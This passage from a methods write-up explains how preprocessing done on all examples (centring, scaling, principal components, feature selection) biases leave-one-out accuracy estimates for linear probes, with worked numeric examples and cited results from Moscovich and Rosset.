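Centring the features once, with the mean of all examples, leaks the held-out label only if the probe can fit every label, as it usually can when features outnumber examples. With 100 balanced coin-flip labels, 4,096 independent features and λ = 1, the held-out scores are about 0.98 times the true labels. At λ = 1,000 the leak is weaker, but the estimated accuracy is still about 63%. A researcher who drops the intercept to avoid distributional bias must therefore recompute the mean in every fold. The fast ridge formula for a probe with an intercept has the same leak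 if the researcher centres K but forgets to add 1/n to each leverage.

**Scaling** usually matters much less. For features with thin tails, including the held-out example when computing the standard deviations changes its score by about 1/n, or 1% with 100 examples. A rare extreme value can have a much larger effect. In the earlier example, the standardised value was 9.95 with the held-out example included and about 5,100 without it. Moscovich and Rosset also found that rescaling before a lasso regression can bias the error estimate up or down, depending on the number of features.

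Computing principal components on all the examples, including the held-out one, is harmless if the researcher keeps every component, because that only rotates the activations. Keeping only a few can make the held-out scores much more spread out than scores on new text. With 100 examples and 4,096 independent features, the top ten components contain about 12% of the squared length of each example used to compute them, but only 0.24% of a new example's. A direction with a large share of the variance causes little trouble, since 99 examples locate it almost as well as 100. An earlier study of gene measurements that Moscovich and Rosset cite found that computing components on all the data made the error estimates too optimistic.

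Selecting the features with the highest variance can have the opposite effect. In a simplified model, Moscovich and Rosset proved that the bias in squared error approaches p/n as features are added. The labels in that model have a variance of about p, so the bias is only about 1/n of the label variance, even when p is much larger than n. The bias was more serious in their simulations with heavy-tailed features. With 100 features and 20 to 25 training examples, the estimated error of the fitted model was higher than that of always predicting zero, although the fitted model was actually better.

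Using the labels to select features biases the estimate far more. Suppose the labels are random, and a researcher starts with 4,096 independent features and picks the 16 that differ most between the classes across all 100 examples. Leave-one-out on those 16 features will give an accuracy of about 90%. If the researcher repeats the selection inside each fold, using folds that preserve the class ratio, the estimate falls to about 50%.
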